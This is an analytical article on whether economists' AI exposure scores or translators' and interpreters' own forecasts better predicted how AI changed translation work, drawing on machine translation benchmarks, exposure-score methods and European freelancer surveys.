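# Do workers or economists better predict which skilled tasks AI automates? The case of translation and interpreting

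## What is being predicted and how a forecast can be judged

Forecasts about which skilled work artificial intelligence (AI) will automate come mainly from economists and workers. Economists list the tasks that make up an occupation, rate how much of that work AI could do or speed up, and combine the ratings into one number called an exposure score. Workers base their forecasts on what they know about their own tasks, clients and pay. Anyone choosing a degree or spending money on retraining would like to know which group predicts better. For most professions it is too early to tell, because capable AI reached them only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

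Translators encountered the technology behind ChatGPT years before the chatbot's release. Its neural network design, the transformer, was first used in Google's machine translation in 2017, according to *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, a 2023 article in the newsletter Understanding AI. Marc Eybert-Guillon, who runs a firm that adapts video games for foreign markets, said in the article that people had been predicting the end of the profession for ten years and "it still hasn't happened". Forecasts about translators are therefore old enough to check against years of data on prices, incomes and job counts.

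Translation is also an unusually easy target for automation. Its input and output are both text, developers had decades of human translations to train on, and clients were already buying the work online from people they never met. A forecaster who was right about translators could therefore still be wrong about other skilled workers, such as nurses.

### Translators, interpreters and post-editors

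Translators work on written text, and interpreters work on speech or sign language as people produce it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, the US government's profile of the occupation, interpreters work in three common modes. In simultaneous interpreting, they talk or sign while the speaker continues, which is so tiring that they may work in pairs or small teams. In consecutive interpreting, they wait for the speaker to stop and rely on notes. In sight translation, they read a document aloud in another language. Interpreters mostly can't look up a term or return to a sentence later, as translators can. The bureau counts both in one occupation, so growth in interpreting can hide a fall in translation.

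That occupation had about 73,900 US jobs in 2025, and self-employed people held 28 percent of them. Firms in professional, scientific and technical services, the category that includes translation agencies, had 30 percent, and schools, hospitals and government offices employed most of the rest. Freelancers often get their work through an agency, which takes the client's order, picks a translator, sets the rate and keeps a margin. The price the client pays and the rate the translator receives can therefore change by different amounts. The bureau's wage figures, including its median of $60,170 a year for May 2025, exclude the self-employed, so a fall in freelancers' rates would not change them.

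Much translation work is now post-editing, in which software drafts the translation and a person corrects it. The international standards body ISO (2017) defines two levels. Full post-editing should produce a text comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing only has to make the text comprehensible. A post-editor handles three texts (the original, the machine's draft and the final version), while a translator handles two. One analyst estimated in 2023 that clients pay about 60 percent of the usual price for post-edited work. Whether post-editing is faster depends on the draft, and many translators told Understanding AI that bad drafts took longer to fix than translating from scratch.

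### Machine translation from 2006 to 2026

Google launched Google Translate in 2006 as a statistical system. It estimated which phrases in one language went with which phrases in the other by counting how often they were paired in millions of sentences that people had already translated, then assembled the most probable combination. The output was often ungrammatical but good enough for the gist of a web page. In 2016 Google began moving to neural networks, which encode the whole source sentence as numbers and generate the translation a piece at a time, basing each choice on the full sentence and the words so far. The results were far more fluent, which also made the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

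The large language models that became widely available from late 2022 generate text for many purposes, including translation. They can take in a whole document along with instructions about tone or terminology. The annual Conference on Machine Translation planned to test systems on such instructions in its 2026 contest, including instructions to follow a client's glossary, use formal or informal address, and preserve file formats (WMT, 2026).

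ISO stated in its 2017 standard that no machine translation system had output equal to human translation. That no longer holds for many languages. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, had professional annotators mark errors and, for most language pairs, score each passage out of 100. The organisers had partly selected the texts for difficulty. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs, and in 10 of those it matched or beat the human translation. From English into Russian it scored 83.4, against 70.5 for the human translation. Into Icelandic the human translation scored higher, 87.5 to 77.6. Into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, every system was close to unusable, with scores below 10, and so was the human reference.

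Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that included one. The year before, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, found that they did so in 7 of 11, though with other languages and easier texts. The human translations in these contests are ordinary commissioned jobs, done by professionals but not necessarily checked as a sworn translation or a published novel would be. The annotators' taste also affects the scores.

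Since then, the standard for judging translations has come to depend partly on machines. For 2026, WMT encouraged the people writing its human references to post-edit machine output, and it planned to use no human references for many language pairs. *In the Blind*, a paper from September 2026, reports that the contest's human annotators scored a machine-built reference set as one of 48 competing systems. Older tests are also becoming less useful. *North Small Translate* (2026), a technical report on a translation model, describes an expanded version of the 2024 test set as mostly solved by the best systems.

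Human translators still do better than AI on some texts. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples that contributors wrote specifically to defeat current models. In one, an English sentence mentions two nurses who share the men's 100-metre record, and leading models translate "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses. On the benchmark's evaluation set, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed about 42 percent of examples and Google Translate about 2 percent. Because the examples are deliberately hard, the team does not present these figures as a measure of everyday quality. A side experiment is more relevant to the market. Bilingual annotators gave a sample of the human translations 81 points and Gemini's 77 when they didn't know what each example tested, and 91 and 68 once they did. A client who can't read the target language will notice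 less than these annotators did.

Human translators also do better in languages with little training data. In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), raters gave human translations of medical texts into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, an average of 4.43 out of 5, against 4.02 for a language model's. Human translators do better in literature too, but by a narrower margin. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) gave 15 keen readers the openings of recent novels in a published human translation and an AI one. Comparing short passages side by side, the readers preferred the human version 522 times out of 772. After reading whole excerpts, they preferred it in 19 cases out of 30, which could be chance, and they guessed correctly which version came from AI in only 17 out of 30.

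### Five outcomes that move separately

"AI will automate translation" can be a claim about any of the following:

- capability: AI can do the task to a standard that some client would accept;
- use: clients and agencies actually give the task to AI;
- price: the rate per word for translation, or per hour for interpreting, changes;
- income: what workers earn over a year changes, which depends on the rate and on how much work they get;
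- jobs: the number of people in the occupation changes.

Suppose Helen, a freelancer, translates German machine manuals into English for one agency. She does 10,000 words a week at 10 cents a word and earns $1,000. Five years later, translation software drafts manuals well enough to be worth correcting, so capability has changed. The agency now sends her the drafts to correct, so use has changed too. It pays her 6 cents a word, so the price has fallen by 40 percent.

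Her income could rise or fall. To earn her old $1,000 she has to correct about 16,700 words a week, two-thirds more than she used to translate. If the drafts are good and she manages 20,000, she makes $1,200. If they are poor and she manages 14,000, she makes $840. If she could do 20,000 but the agency has only 10,000 for her, she makes $600 and has half the week free. In each case she is still counted as one self-employed translator, as she was before the software arrived.

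The number of translators equals the words that clients pay people to translate or correct in a year, divided by the words each translator handles in a year. Post-editing raises the number of words each translator handles. It can also raise the volume of paid human work, because clients order more translation when it is cheaper, while software that needs no human check lowers that volume. If each translator's output doubles, half the jobs disappear if the volume of paid human work stays the same, and employment holds steady only if that volume doubles too. A forecaster can therefore predict the technology correctly and still get employment wrong by misjudging how much more translation clients will buy at a lower price. Understanding AI reports, from official US data, that jobs for translators and interpreters grew 19 percent between 2010 and 2021, while median pay fell 8 percent after inflation.

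AI may also be able to do a task before people use it for that task. Zouhar and colleagues note that the public still regards automatic translation as unreliable, and suggest that one serious error may be enough to break a user's trust. Courts and government agencies may require a human expert to approve a translation, however good the draft. Conversely, a client with no budget may use a poor machine translation because the alternative is no translation.

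### Four forecasters and four tests

Translators, interpreters and other workers tend to make forecasts about their own job or pay, often without a firm date. In a May 2023 poll by CNBC and SurveyMonkey, almost a quarter of American workers feared losing their jobs to AI in the next few years. That period has no clear end, so it is hard to say when such a forecast would be wrong. Fear also doesn't reliably show what people expect, since a person can dread something and think it unlikely.

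Exposure scores describe what AI can do, or at most how it might be used, and give no dates, yet readers take them as forecasts of job loss. Michelle Yin, an economist at Northwestern University, objects to this in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026). Yin argues that partly automating some tasks, raising productivity and eliminating jobs are separate questions that public debate combines into a single indicator.

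Government projection offices forecast jobs directly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of interpreters and translators to grow by 2 percent, or 1,500 jobs, between 2025 and 2035. In surveys, AI researchers, the fourth group, usually estimate the year in which machines will match people at a given task. These are forecasts of capability and don't cover how clients will respond. Two forecasters from different groups can therefore seem to contradict each other and both be right.

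The loosest test of a forecast is whether the occupations that the forecaster ranked near the top changed more than those near the bottom. This test suits exposure scores, which have no natural unit. It requires data on many occupations, so data on translators alone can't provide it, and it depends on a stable ranking. Yin and co-authors had four AI models rate the same official task descriptions. The share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent across the models, and higher exposure went with job losses under one model's ratings and with job gains under another's.

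Direction means whether a named outcome rose or fell. A random guess would be right half the time, and a forecast that employment will rise is more likely to be right than one that it will fall, since the number of jobs in the economy usually grows over a decade. A correct forecast of decline is therefore better evidence of skill. A forecast also has to name its outcome, because "Translators will suffer" is right about Helen's rate per word but wrong about her income in the version where she makes $1,200.

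Warnings about translation are most open to criticism on timing. A prediction that software will replace translators, without a date, can never be proved wrong, and a translator who quit in 2013 because of one may have given up ten years of decent work. Understanding AI's 2023 article did give a time frame, predicting job losses over decades rather than years.

The most demanding test of a forecast is whether it gets the size of the change right, and official projections are best suited to this test. An archived edition of the bureau's *Interpreters and Translators* profile gives 58,400 jobs for 2010 and projects 42 percent growth by 2020, an increase of 24,600. This implies 83,000 jobs in 2020, which readers can compare with the later count.

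If a forecast gets the size of a change in employment wrong, the error still doesn't show what AI did, because the number of interpreters and translators also depends on immigration, military needs, school budgets and the demand for sign language interpreting on video calls. AI's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, so they have to estimate it from occupations, language pairs or regions that AI affected less over the same years. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how comparable those groups are.

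## The case for economists' exposure scores

Economists who build exposure scores argue that a list of tasks gives earlier warning than job statistics. An official count of translators shows a loss only after it has happened, and it also changes for reasons other than AI. With a task list, anyone who can judge which tasks AI does well can identify, before people lose work, the occupations it is likely to change most. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave this as a reason for the score it published in March 2026, hoping it could "help identify the most vulnerable jobs before displacement is visible".

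For translators, economists' exposure scores seem to have provided a warning that job counts did not. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) released their first ratings four months after ChatGPT appeared. Their human raters judged that language models could directly speed up a larger share of tasks for interpreters and translators than for any other US occupation. Official figures available at the time still showed that the occupation had grown over the previous decade. Two years later, in *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used records of conversations with Microsoft's chatbot and ranked the same occupation first of 785.

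Exposure scores also let economists compare occupations. Translators know their own trade but can't say whether accountants are more exposed to AI. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, describes about a thousand occupations in the same format, so economists can rank them all by the same rules.

### How the scores are made

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University produced the best-known early score in 2013. According to Epoch AI, a research group that has reviewed the methods, Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers whether machines could soon do all the work of each of 70 occupations. They then took nine O*NET variables for things that machines did badly, in three areas: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They fitted a statistical model relating these variables to the researchers' answers and used it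 to estimate a probability of automation for the remaining occupations. These estimates were therefore based on similarity to the first 70 occupations, and no expert had to consider whether software could do the work of the others.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans based their scores on the progress of AI itself, using a method that del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain in their review, *AI and jobs*. Felten's team took a set of AI applications, such as image recognition and language modelling, and measures of how fast each was improving. They paid people on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge how each application related to the abilities that O*NET lists, such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness. An occupation's score adds up these links, giving more weight to the abilities that matter most in the job. The scores are relative, so they can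 show that actuaries depend more than dancers on abilities that AI is acquiring, but not what share of an actuary's work AI could do.

Michael Webb used patents to score exposure. He identified AI patents by keywords such as "neural network", extracted verb-noun pairs from their titles (such as "diagnose" and "disease"), and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. More overlap meant a higher score. Patents record what inventors have built, so the method doesn't rely on experts' forecasts, but it can miss a match when patents and task descriptions use different words for the same thing.

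Eloundou and colleagues, from OpenAI, the research organisation OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, asked a more precise question about each of O*NET's 19,265 tasks. Would access to a large language model cut the time the task takes by at least half, at equal quality? They counted quality as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The possible answers were:

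- direct exposure (E1): a chatbot alone would halve the time;
- exposure with added software (E2): a chatbot alone would not, but software built on top of one could;
- no exposure (E0): the model would save little time, or the quality would fall.

Tasks that need image capabilities had a separate label but were ultimately counted in the E2 group. The human raters were the authors, along with contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. The team also had GPT-4 rate all the tasks using a similar rubric.

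Eloundou and colleagues used these labels to calculate three scores for the share of an occupation's tasks that are exposed. Alpha counts only E1 tasks, beta adds E2 tasks at half weight, and zeta adds them at full weight.

In an invented occupation with 17 tasks, the raters label 10 as directly exposed, 4 as exposed only with added software, and 3 as not exposed. If the middle group counts for nothing, the score is 10/17, or 0.59. At half weight it is (10 + 2)/17, or 0.71, and at full weight 14/17, or 0.82. A score of 0.82 means that with the right software a worker could finish 14 of the 17 tasks in half the time or less, not that AI could do 82 percent of the job. If each task took up an equal part of the week and AI exactly halved the time for those 14, the same work would take 41 percent less time.

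The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, extended this approach beyond the United States. It used the tasks in the international classification of occupations, which 73 countries follow, and asked ChatGPT to rate each task and justify the rating. The classification doesn't show which tasks matter most, so the researchers weighted them equally. Their first version, from 2023, put 5.5 percent of jobs in high-income countries in the category with the highest potential for automation, compared with 0.4 percent in low-income countries, where fewer people do office work. The 2025 version also draws on a survey of workers.

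The two newest scores are observed-usage measures, which use records of what people do with AI. Tomlinson and colleagues, all at Microsoft at the time, sampled about 200,000 American conversations with the company's free Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. GPT-4o compared each conversation with 332 general work activities from O*NET, once for what the user wanted and once for what the chatbot did. The two often differ. For example, when a user is trying to solve a computer problem, the chatbot is giving technical advice.

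An activity counts towards an occupation's score if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of activity in the sample. For each activity that counts, the researchers multiply the share of conversations in which the chatbot completed the task by the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. They add up the results for an occupation's activities, weighted by their importance to the job, and average the figures for users and the chatbot.

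For interpreters and translators, activities that pass the threshold for appearing in the chatbot's traffic make up 98 percent of the work, by weight. The completion rate is 88 percent. The chatbot could handle at least a moderate part of the activity in 57 percent of cases, and only a small part in the rest. Multiplying the three figures gives the published score of 0.492.

Anthropic's measure, by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, is stricter about what counts as use. A task scores above zero only if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude and is rated 0.5 or above by Eloundou and colleagues. Use in which Claude does the whole task gets full weight, and use in which it helps a person gets half. If Claude did the whole task in 60% of its use and helped a person in the other 40%, the task would score 0.6 + 0.2, or 0.8. The occupation's score is the average across its tasks,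 weighted by the time workers spend on each.

Measures of observed use give much lower numbers than judgments of what is feasible. For computer and mathematical occupations, Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings cover 94 percent of the work, while observed use of Claude covers 33 percent. Some of the difference comes from law, habit or missing software. The ratings include authorising a prescription refill among the tasks a language model could speed up, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

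### How interpreters and translators score

The figures below use different scales. Frey and Osborne report a probability, Eloundou and colleagues report shares of tasks, and Microsoft reports an index that is most useful for comparing occupations.

| Score | Interpreters and translators | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 38% (as usually reported) | below the median occupation (59%) |
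| Eloundou and colleagues, human raters, direct exposure only | 76.5% | 1st |
| The same, added software at half weight | 82.4% | 3rd |
| The same, added software at full weight | about 88% | 16th at best |
| Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 as rater, direct exposure only | no higher than 90.9% | outside the top five |
| The same, added software at half weight | no higher than 95.2% | outside the top five |
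| Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025 | 0.492 | 1st of 785 |

The 88 percent follows from the two published figures above it, because the half-weight score is always midway between the other two. All three scores would result from a list of 17 tasks if the raters had labelled 13 as directly exposed, 2 as exposed with added software and 2 as not exposed. The occupation ranks lower at full weight because the raters labelled every task in 15 other occupations, including mathematicians and tax preparers, as at least partly exposed.

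GPT-4's ratings are harder to interpret. Translators could have scored 90 percent, well above the human raters' figure, and still missed GPT-4's top five, which began with mathematicians at 100 percent. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that both the human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble with tasks that existing technology could already automate reasonably well, such as making reservations. Translation fits that description better than almost any other skilled task. A rater who assumes translators already use translation software may conclude that a chatbot would save them little more time.

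Epoch AI compared exposure scores with case studies of AI in customer support, translation, software engineering and management consulting. It found that, among the older scores, the 2021 version of Felten and co-authors' score rated all four kinds of work as highly exposed. A crowdsourced score from 2018, by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, generally rated them lower.

Anthropic's discussion of the most exposed occupations lists computer programmers (75 percent), data entry keyers (67 percent), customer service representatives and financial analysts. It doesn't mention interpreters or translators, although Microsoft's measure, which also uses records of real conversations, ranks them first. Tomlinson and colleagues note that use of Claude leans towards coding and mathematics, while Copilot was a free chatbot for the general public. People without a translator's training often want a letter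 or web page translated. Anthropic also counts only work-related use.

### Did the scores forecast the change or record it?

Frey and Osborne are the only economists in the table who made their prediction before neural machine translation arrived in 2016, and their score is the least impressive. It put interpreters and translators in the safer half of occupations three years before Google Translate became fluent. Their method probably rated the job as safer because it treated creative and social skills as protection, and writing and speaking for other people seems to require a lot of both.

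The 38 percent figure is the probability that machines could do the entire job, so one occupation cannot refute it. Testing it would take a large group of occupations with similar scores, to see whether machines took over about four in ten. The score did fail as a ranking. A student in 2013 who compared translation with other careers would have found it rated safer than most, but later scores show the opposite.

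Felten and co-authors have a better claim to foresight because they published their 2021 score before ChatGPT existed. But machine translation had already changed the market by then. Epoch AI cites a study by Yilmaz and co-authors that compared language pairs on an online freelance market before and after Google introduced neural translation for them in 2016 and 2017. The value of translation transactions in those pairs fell by about 30 percent relative to other pairs. The fall was mostly in routine translation and did not affect "transcreation", the freer adaptation of a text for a new audience.

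When Eloundou and colleagues ranked interpreters and translators among the occupations most exposed to AI in 2023, AI had been taking paid work from some translators for about six years. Their raters judged what models like those behind ChatGPT could do at the time, plus what developers could build on top of them. For written translation, this was closer to measurement than prediction. Microsoft's and Anthropic's scores are based on records of AI use, so they can show a change early, but only once people have started using AI for the task.

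Early measurement is still useful. A score based on chatbot use could pick up a change in freelancers' work that the bureau's wage figures miss. The number of jobs had not fallen by 2021, so a reader could have treated a high score as a forecast of a fall.

The scores deserve more credit for occupations where the technology was new. If the method was right about translation, where there was already evidence to check it against, that is some reason to trust it on paralegals or market analysts. Epoch AI found that Eloundou and colleagues' ratings matched all four of its case studies, but called the match arguably unsurprising because those studies covered the sort of work that systems like GPT do well.

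### Weights, raters and disagreement

The weight given to tasks that need added software can determine how many people count as exposed. In *Who Counts as Exposed* (November 2026), the MIT researchers Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi recalculated Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 ratings with different weights and counted the American workers in occupations that scored above 0.5. They found 5.5 million at a weight of zero, 36.2 million at the usual weight of one half, and 74.1 million at full weight.

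Mouchel and colleagues call the weight "a choice that no data can settle". It sets how much to count tasks that depend on software nobody has built yet, and the right amount depends on what the score is for. Someone planning a retraining programme for the next decade might reasonably count these tasks in full, while someone explaining last year's layoffs should probably ignore them. Mouchel and colleagues advise publishing the results for several weights.

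The choice of weight matters much less for interpreters and translators. Their score rises from 76.5 percent at a weight of zero to about 88 percent at full weight, because the raters thought a chatbot alone could speed up most of their tasks. But their rank falls from first to sixteenth or lower, so anyone who cites the first place should say which version of the score it comes from.

Economists' scores also disagree with one another, and the older ones disagree badly. Epoch AI compared the AI-focused scores from before ChatGPT, occupation by occupation. The two that agreed best, by Felten and by Brynjolfsson and their co-authors, shared only 8 percent of their variance, so an occupation's place on one is a very poor guide to its place on the other. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports a correlation of 0.31 between Webb's patent scores and Felten's, where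 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Scores that far apart can't all be good forecasts of the same thing. Defenders can reply that the scores measure different technologies, since Webb's patents cover systems that sort produce or read scans, and language models barely existed when he collected them.

The newer scores agree much better. Tomlinson and colleagues' score, based on records of AI use, has a correlation of 0.73 with Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings. Schaal had AI models rate the same O*NET tasks on different criteria: how much human performance varies, how much unwritten know-how the task takes, how much training data exists, and how differently the brain and a neural network do the task. The resulting score has a correlation of 0.72 with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. This agreement is the best reply to the charge that the scores are arbitrary, but the scores aren't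 fully independent. Schaal and Eloundou's team used the same task descriptions, and both relied on language models as raters. Anthropic's measure assigns zero to any task that scored below 0.5 in 2023, so it can't contradict the earlier ratings on those tasks.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has responded to the disagreement by combining scores. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, use three scores of what AI could do (Felten's, Eloundou's, and one by Andrea Eisfeldt and co-authors that used GPT-3.5 as the rater) and the two measures of observed usage from Anthropic and Microsoft. BLS converted each to a percentile rank, took the median rank within each of the two groups, and sorted 831 occupations into four categories from low to very high. The median limits the effect of one unusual score, but it can't correct an error that most of the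 scores share, and the three scores of what AI could do are all based on AI from mid-2023 or earlier.

The raters are another source of doubt. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed 81 percent of the time. Each labelled only about 15 percent of tasks that way, so they would have agreed on about 75 percent of tasks if they had assigned those labels at random. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. It was higher for the versions that include added software, at 0.59 with half weight and 0.65 with full weight. When the team gave GPT-4 a slightly reworded rubric, its half-weight ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with its earlier ones.

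Newer AI models differ mainly in how high they score tasks overall. The wide spread that Michelle Yin and co-authors found between AI raters fits this pattern. Mouchel and colleagues had seven models rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs. On the tasks used for calibration, the models' average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.37. The researchers also gave the models news articles and research abstracts about the task, facts about the workplace, and an instruction to break the task into steps. This cut the average score across all seven models from 0.47 to 0.31 but did not make them better at ranking tasks.

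Exposure rankings are more reliable than exact exposure levels. Schaal found correlations above 0.8 between the ratings that different reasoning models gave the same tasks. Across occupations, Mouchel and colleagues' final index had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the 2023 ratings at the usual weight, though only 0.54 when they counted direct exposure alone. The claim that translators are more exposed than most people is therefore much stronger than any claim that AI exposes an exact percentage of their work.

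None of this shows whether the raters understood the work. Eloundou and colleagues admit that their raters came from a narrow range of occupations, and that good labels would require people who do each job or know it in depth. A chatbot expert may see "translate a contract" as a single task that takes a few seconds, even though a legal translator may spend most of the time checking how a term works in two legal systems, which a quick draft doesn't shorten. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that workers may also misjudge the technology, overrating it because they fear for their jobs or underrating it because they haven't seen what it can do.

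### One score for two jobs

Like the bureau, O*NET puts interpreting and translating in one occupation, and so does every score that uses its list. Suppose that eight of the 17 invented tasks from the earlier example belong only to translators, five belong only to interpreters, and four belong to both. Raters label seven of the translator-only tasks as directly exposed and one as exposed with added software. They label two of the interpreter-only tasks as exposed with added software and three as not exposed. Of the shared tasks, they label three as directly exposed and one as exposed with added software.

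The combined score at half weight is still 0.71. On their own, translators, with 12 tasks, would score 11/12, or 0.92, and interpreters, with 9 tasks, would score 4.5/9, or 0.50. The published score would therefore overstate exposure for a sign language interpreter and understate it for a translator of manuals.

Weighting by time, as Anthropic does, wouldn't fix this, because the average time on each task would still mix the two groups. Averaging the hours of Helen, the freelancer who translates machine manuals all week, with those of a court interpreter would give a poor description of Helen's work.

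The 2026 ratings suggest that a single score is most likely to mislead for live speech. In Mouchel and colleagues' index, the largest reductions from the 2023 ratings were in occupations with physical constraints or real-time interaction. The score for court reporters, who take down speech as people talk, fell from 0.96 to 0.21. Like interpreters, they can't stop the speaker. The two sets of ratings differ in models, rubric and instructions, so the drop doesn't show which figure is right, and speech technology may have made the lower one an underestimate. But a score that can change this much is a poor guide to the interpreting half of the occupation. Because each task has its own label, a researcher could calculate separate scores for translation and interpreting, though they would have to decide which tasks belong to each.

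### Scores without dates

Most makers of the scores don't claim to make forecasts with them. Eloundou and colleagues say they don't predict when developers will build the technology or when people will adopt it. They define exposure as a proxy for economic impact, without saying whether AI will help workers or replace them. BLS warns that its categories don't forecast employment or wages, or estimate how likely anyone is to adopt AI or replace workers with it. Mouchel and colleagues think the main ethical risk of publishing a score is that people will read it as a forecast of job loss.

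Tomlinson and colleagues explain why predictions about tasks can't safely be extended to jobs. Cash machines took over a central task of bank tellers, yet the number of tellers rose because branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent their time on customers instead. An accurate task score for tellers could still have led someone to predict that their employment would fall.

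Frey and Osborne came closer to a dated forecast, since they asked about technology that experts could foresee within roughly two decades. But that period applied only to what machines would be able to do, and they gave no date for when the machines would be used. Epoch AI found that, of the approaches it reviewed, only surveys that ask experts directly for a year give explicit dates.

A defender of the scores can accept all this and still find them useful. Someone choosing between two degrees may not need to know when the work will change, as long as the ranking is right and exposure tends to come before the change. The evidence from translation supports this modest claim for ability scores such as Felten's and for developments since 2023. It doesn't support a claim about timing, because the scores that ranked translators highest appeared after translators had already lost some work to software.

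## The case for translators' and interpreters' own forecasts

The case for translators' own forecasts is more about how AI would change the work than how many jobs would go. Supporters say people in the trade expected agencies to send them machine drafts to correct, and to pay less for this than for translating. They also expected machines to take routine texts first, along with the easy jobs on which beginners learn, while experienced people kept the specialist work. Exposure scores don't measure any of this. The occupation's score would be the same whether Helen, the freelancer who translates machine manuals, was translating fewer words at her old rate or correcting many more at a lower one.

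The best evidence of what translators expected, and when, is the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS). A European association of translation companies started it in 2013 and now runs it with partners including FIT Europe, a federation of translators' associations. Freelancers, agencies, in-house translation departments, teachers and students answer separate questionnaires. Between 636 and 919 freelancers took part in each edition from 2022 to 2025, nearly all in Europe.

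### What people in the trade expected before 2020

People in the trade worried about machine translation before it could replace much of their work. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2022* (2022) reports that respondents to the first survey, in 2013, mostly saw it as a threat and that few agencies saw it as an opportunity. Google's translation software still used statistical methods then, and the number of US translators and interpreters kept growing for years. By 2022, 65 percent of agencies saw the better quality of neural machine translation as an opportunity.

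Freelancers' early views are harder to establish, because ELIS Research did not analyse their answers separately until 2017. That year 23 percent of them never used translation memory, software that stores past translations and suggests them for similar sentences. By 2022 the share was 12 percent. In a survey in Croatia published in 2010, 27 subtitlers complained about low pay and tight deadlines. In a similar survey published in 2022, 111 audiovisual translators made the same complaints and also worried about technological disruption.

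Other translators were confident, and had reason to be. Marc Eybert-Guillon remarked in 2023 that people had been predicting the end of the profession for ten years, which was a fair summary of how the earlier warnings had turned out. In early 2022, freelancers' expectations for the language market as a whole were at their highest since 2016, according to ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2023* (2023).

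Neither the worried nor the confident answers included a date or a rate per word, so they are hard to score for accuracy. But they don't support the idea that translators as a group saw the change coming in the 2010s.

### From a split in 2022 to alarm in 2025

Freelancers were divided over machine translation ten months before ChatGPT appeared. Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022* (2022), an article on a language-industry news site, reports that 745 freelancers answered the survey's 2022 edition between 7 and 31 January. Of these, 41 percent saw better machine translation as a threat and 35 percent as an opportunity. More of them worried about price pressure (77 percent) and the economic climate (66 percent) than about machine translation and interpreting (54 percent). Slightly more than 70 percent used machine translation, half of these only occasionally, and it was used in 23 percent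 of freelancers' projects.

By the 2023 edition, ChatGPT was in the news, and freelancers described AI only as a threat. Their opinions of machine translation and post-editing were still fairly balanced, but many wrote angry comments. They said pressure on rates forced them to accept more work, and less interesting work, and some used words such as "illegal" and "corruption". ELIS Research compared these comments with the answers to the other questions and concluded that the negative mood was "not supported by most actual survey data".

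A year later, the other answers had worsened too. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2024* (2024), for the first time since the survey began, more freelancers reported a fall in work than a rise, and the same was true of prices. The share who thought they could build a sustainable future on freelance work fell from 63 to 51 percent. In the same year, the Society of Authors, a UK trade union whose members include translators, found that over a third of the translators it surveyed had lost work to generative AI and that 43 percent reported lower income.

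Some UK translators were less gloomy. Akiko Sakamoto of Kansai University and colleagues surveyed 381 members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), a UK professional body, in August and September 2024. According to ITI's *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026), 66 percent intended to stay in the profession for at least five years, and respondents were moderately satisfied with their work overall. Only a quarter felt their pay was fair for their experience. In written comments, 78 people mentioned a lack of work and 30 said they were considering leaving.

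In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), the share of freelancers who saw freelancing as viable in the long term dropped below half, and 23 percent were considering giving it up. Confidence fell at every career stage. Freelancers who were just starting out had become more confident in 2024, but that gain had disappeared by 2025.

*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) is the most recent detailed survey. In November and December 2025, Bowker and Rodrigues invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association to take part, and 175 completed the questionnaire. They also counted partial responses, so the totals vary by question. Of the 307 respondents who said how they felt about AI in the profession, 44 percent had mixed feelings, over a quarter were positive and just over a fifth were negative. Of the 197 who answered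 whether the arrival of AI tools was making them think of leaving the profession, 29.4 percent said yes, 52.8 percent said no, and the rest were undecided.

By 2026 some professional bodies had admitted that they underestimated the technology. The Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), another UK body, concluded at a strategy day in January that AI had improved much faster over the past year than expected. CIOL's *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026) adds that linguists have long told the public that AI performs poorly in non-European languages, but that this is probably out of date for a growing number of those languages.

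### How the year-ahead forecasts turned out

ELIS Research asks respondents whether their own activity rose or fell in the past year, and what they expect for the coming year. Comparing each year's expectations with the activity reported in the next edition is the closest the trade has to scoring its own forecasts.

The results are net percentages, the share of respondents who report an increase minus the share who report a decrease. If 40 freelancers out of 100 expect more work, 15 expect less and 45 expect no change, the net figure is +25. It measures how widespread an expectation is, not how large the rise or fall will be.

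| Year | Freelancers expected | Freelancers reported | Agencies expected | Agencies reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | +24 | +15 | +71 | +50 |
| 2022 | +26 | lower than expected | +71 | +21 |
| 2023 | +25 | −4 | almost +60 | −1 |
| 2024 | +3 | a fall (−0.31 on a scale from −2 to +2) | +10 | a fall (−0.40 on the same scale) |

Freelancers were too optimistic every time. They got the direction right for 2021, when the market was recovering from the pandemic. For 2023 and 2024, the years that matter most here, they expected work to increase but reported a decrease. Simply predicting that 2024 would be like 2023, when activity had already fallen, would have been more accurate.

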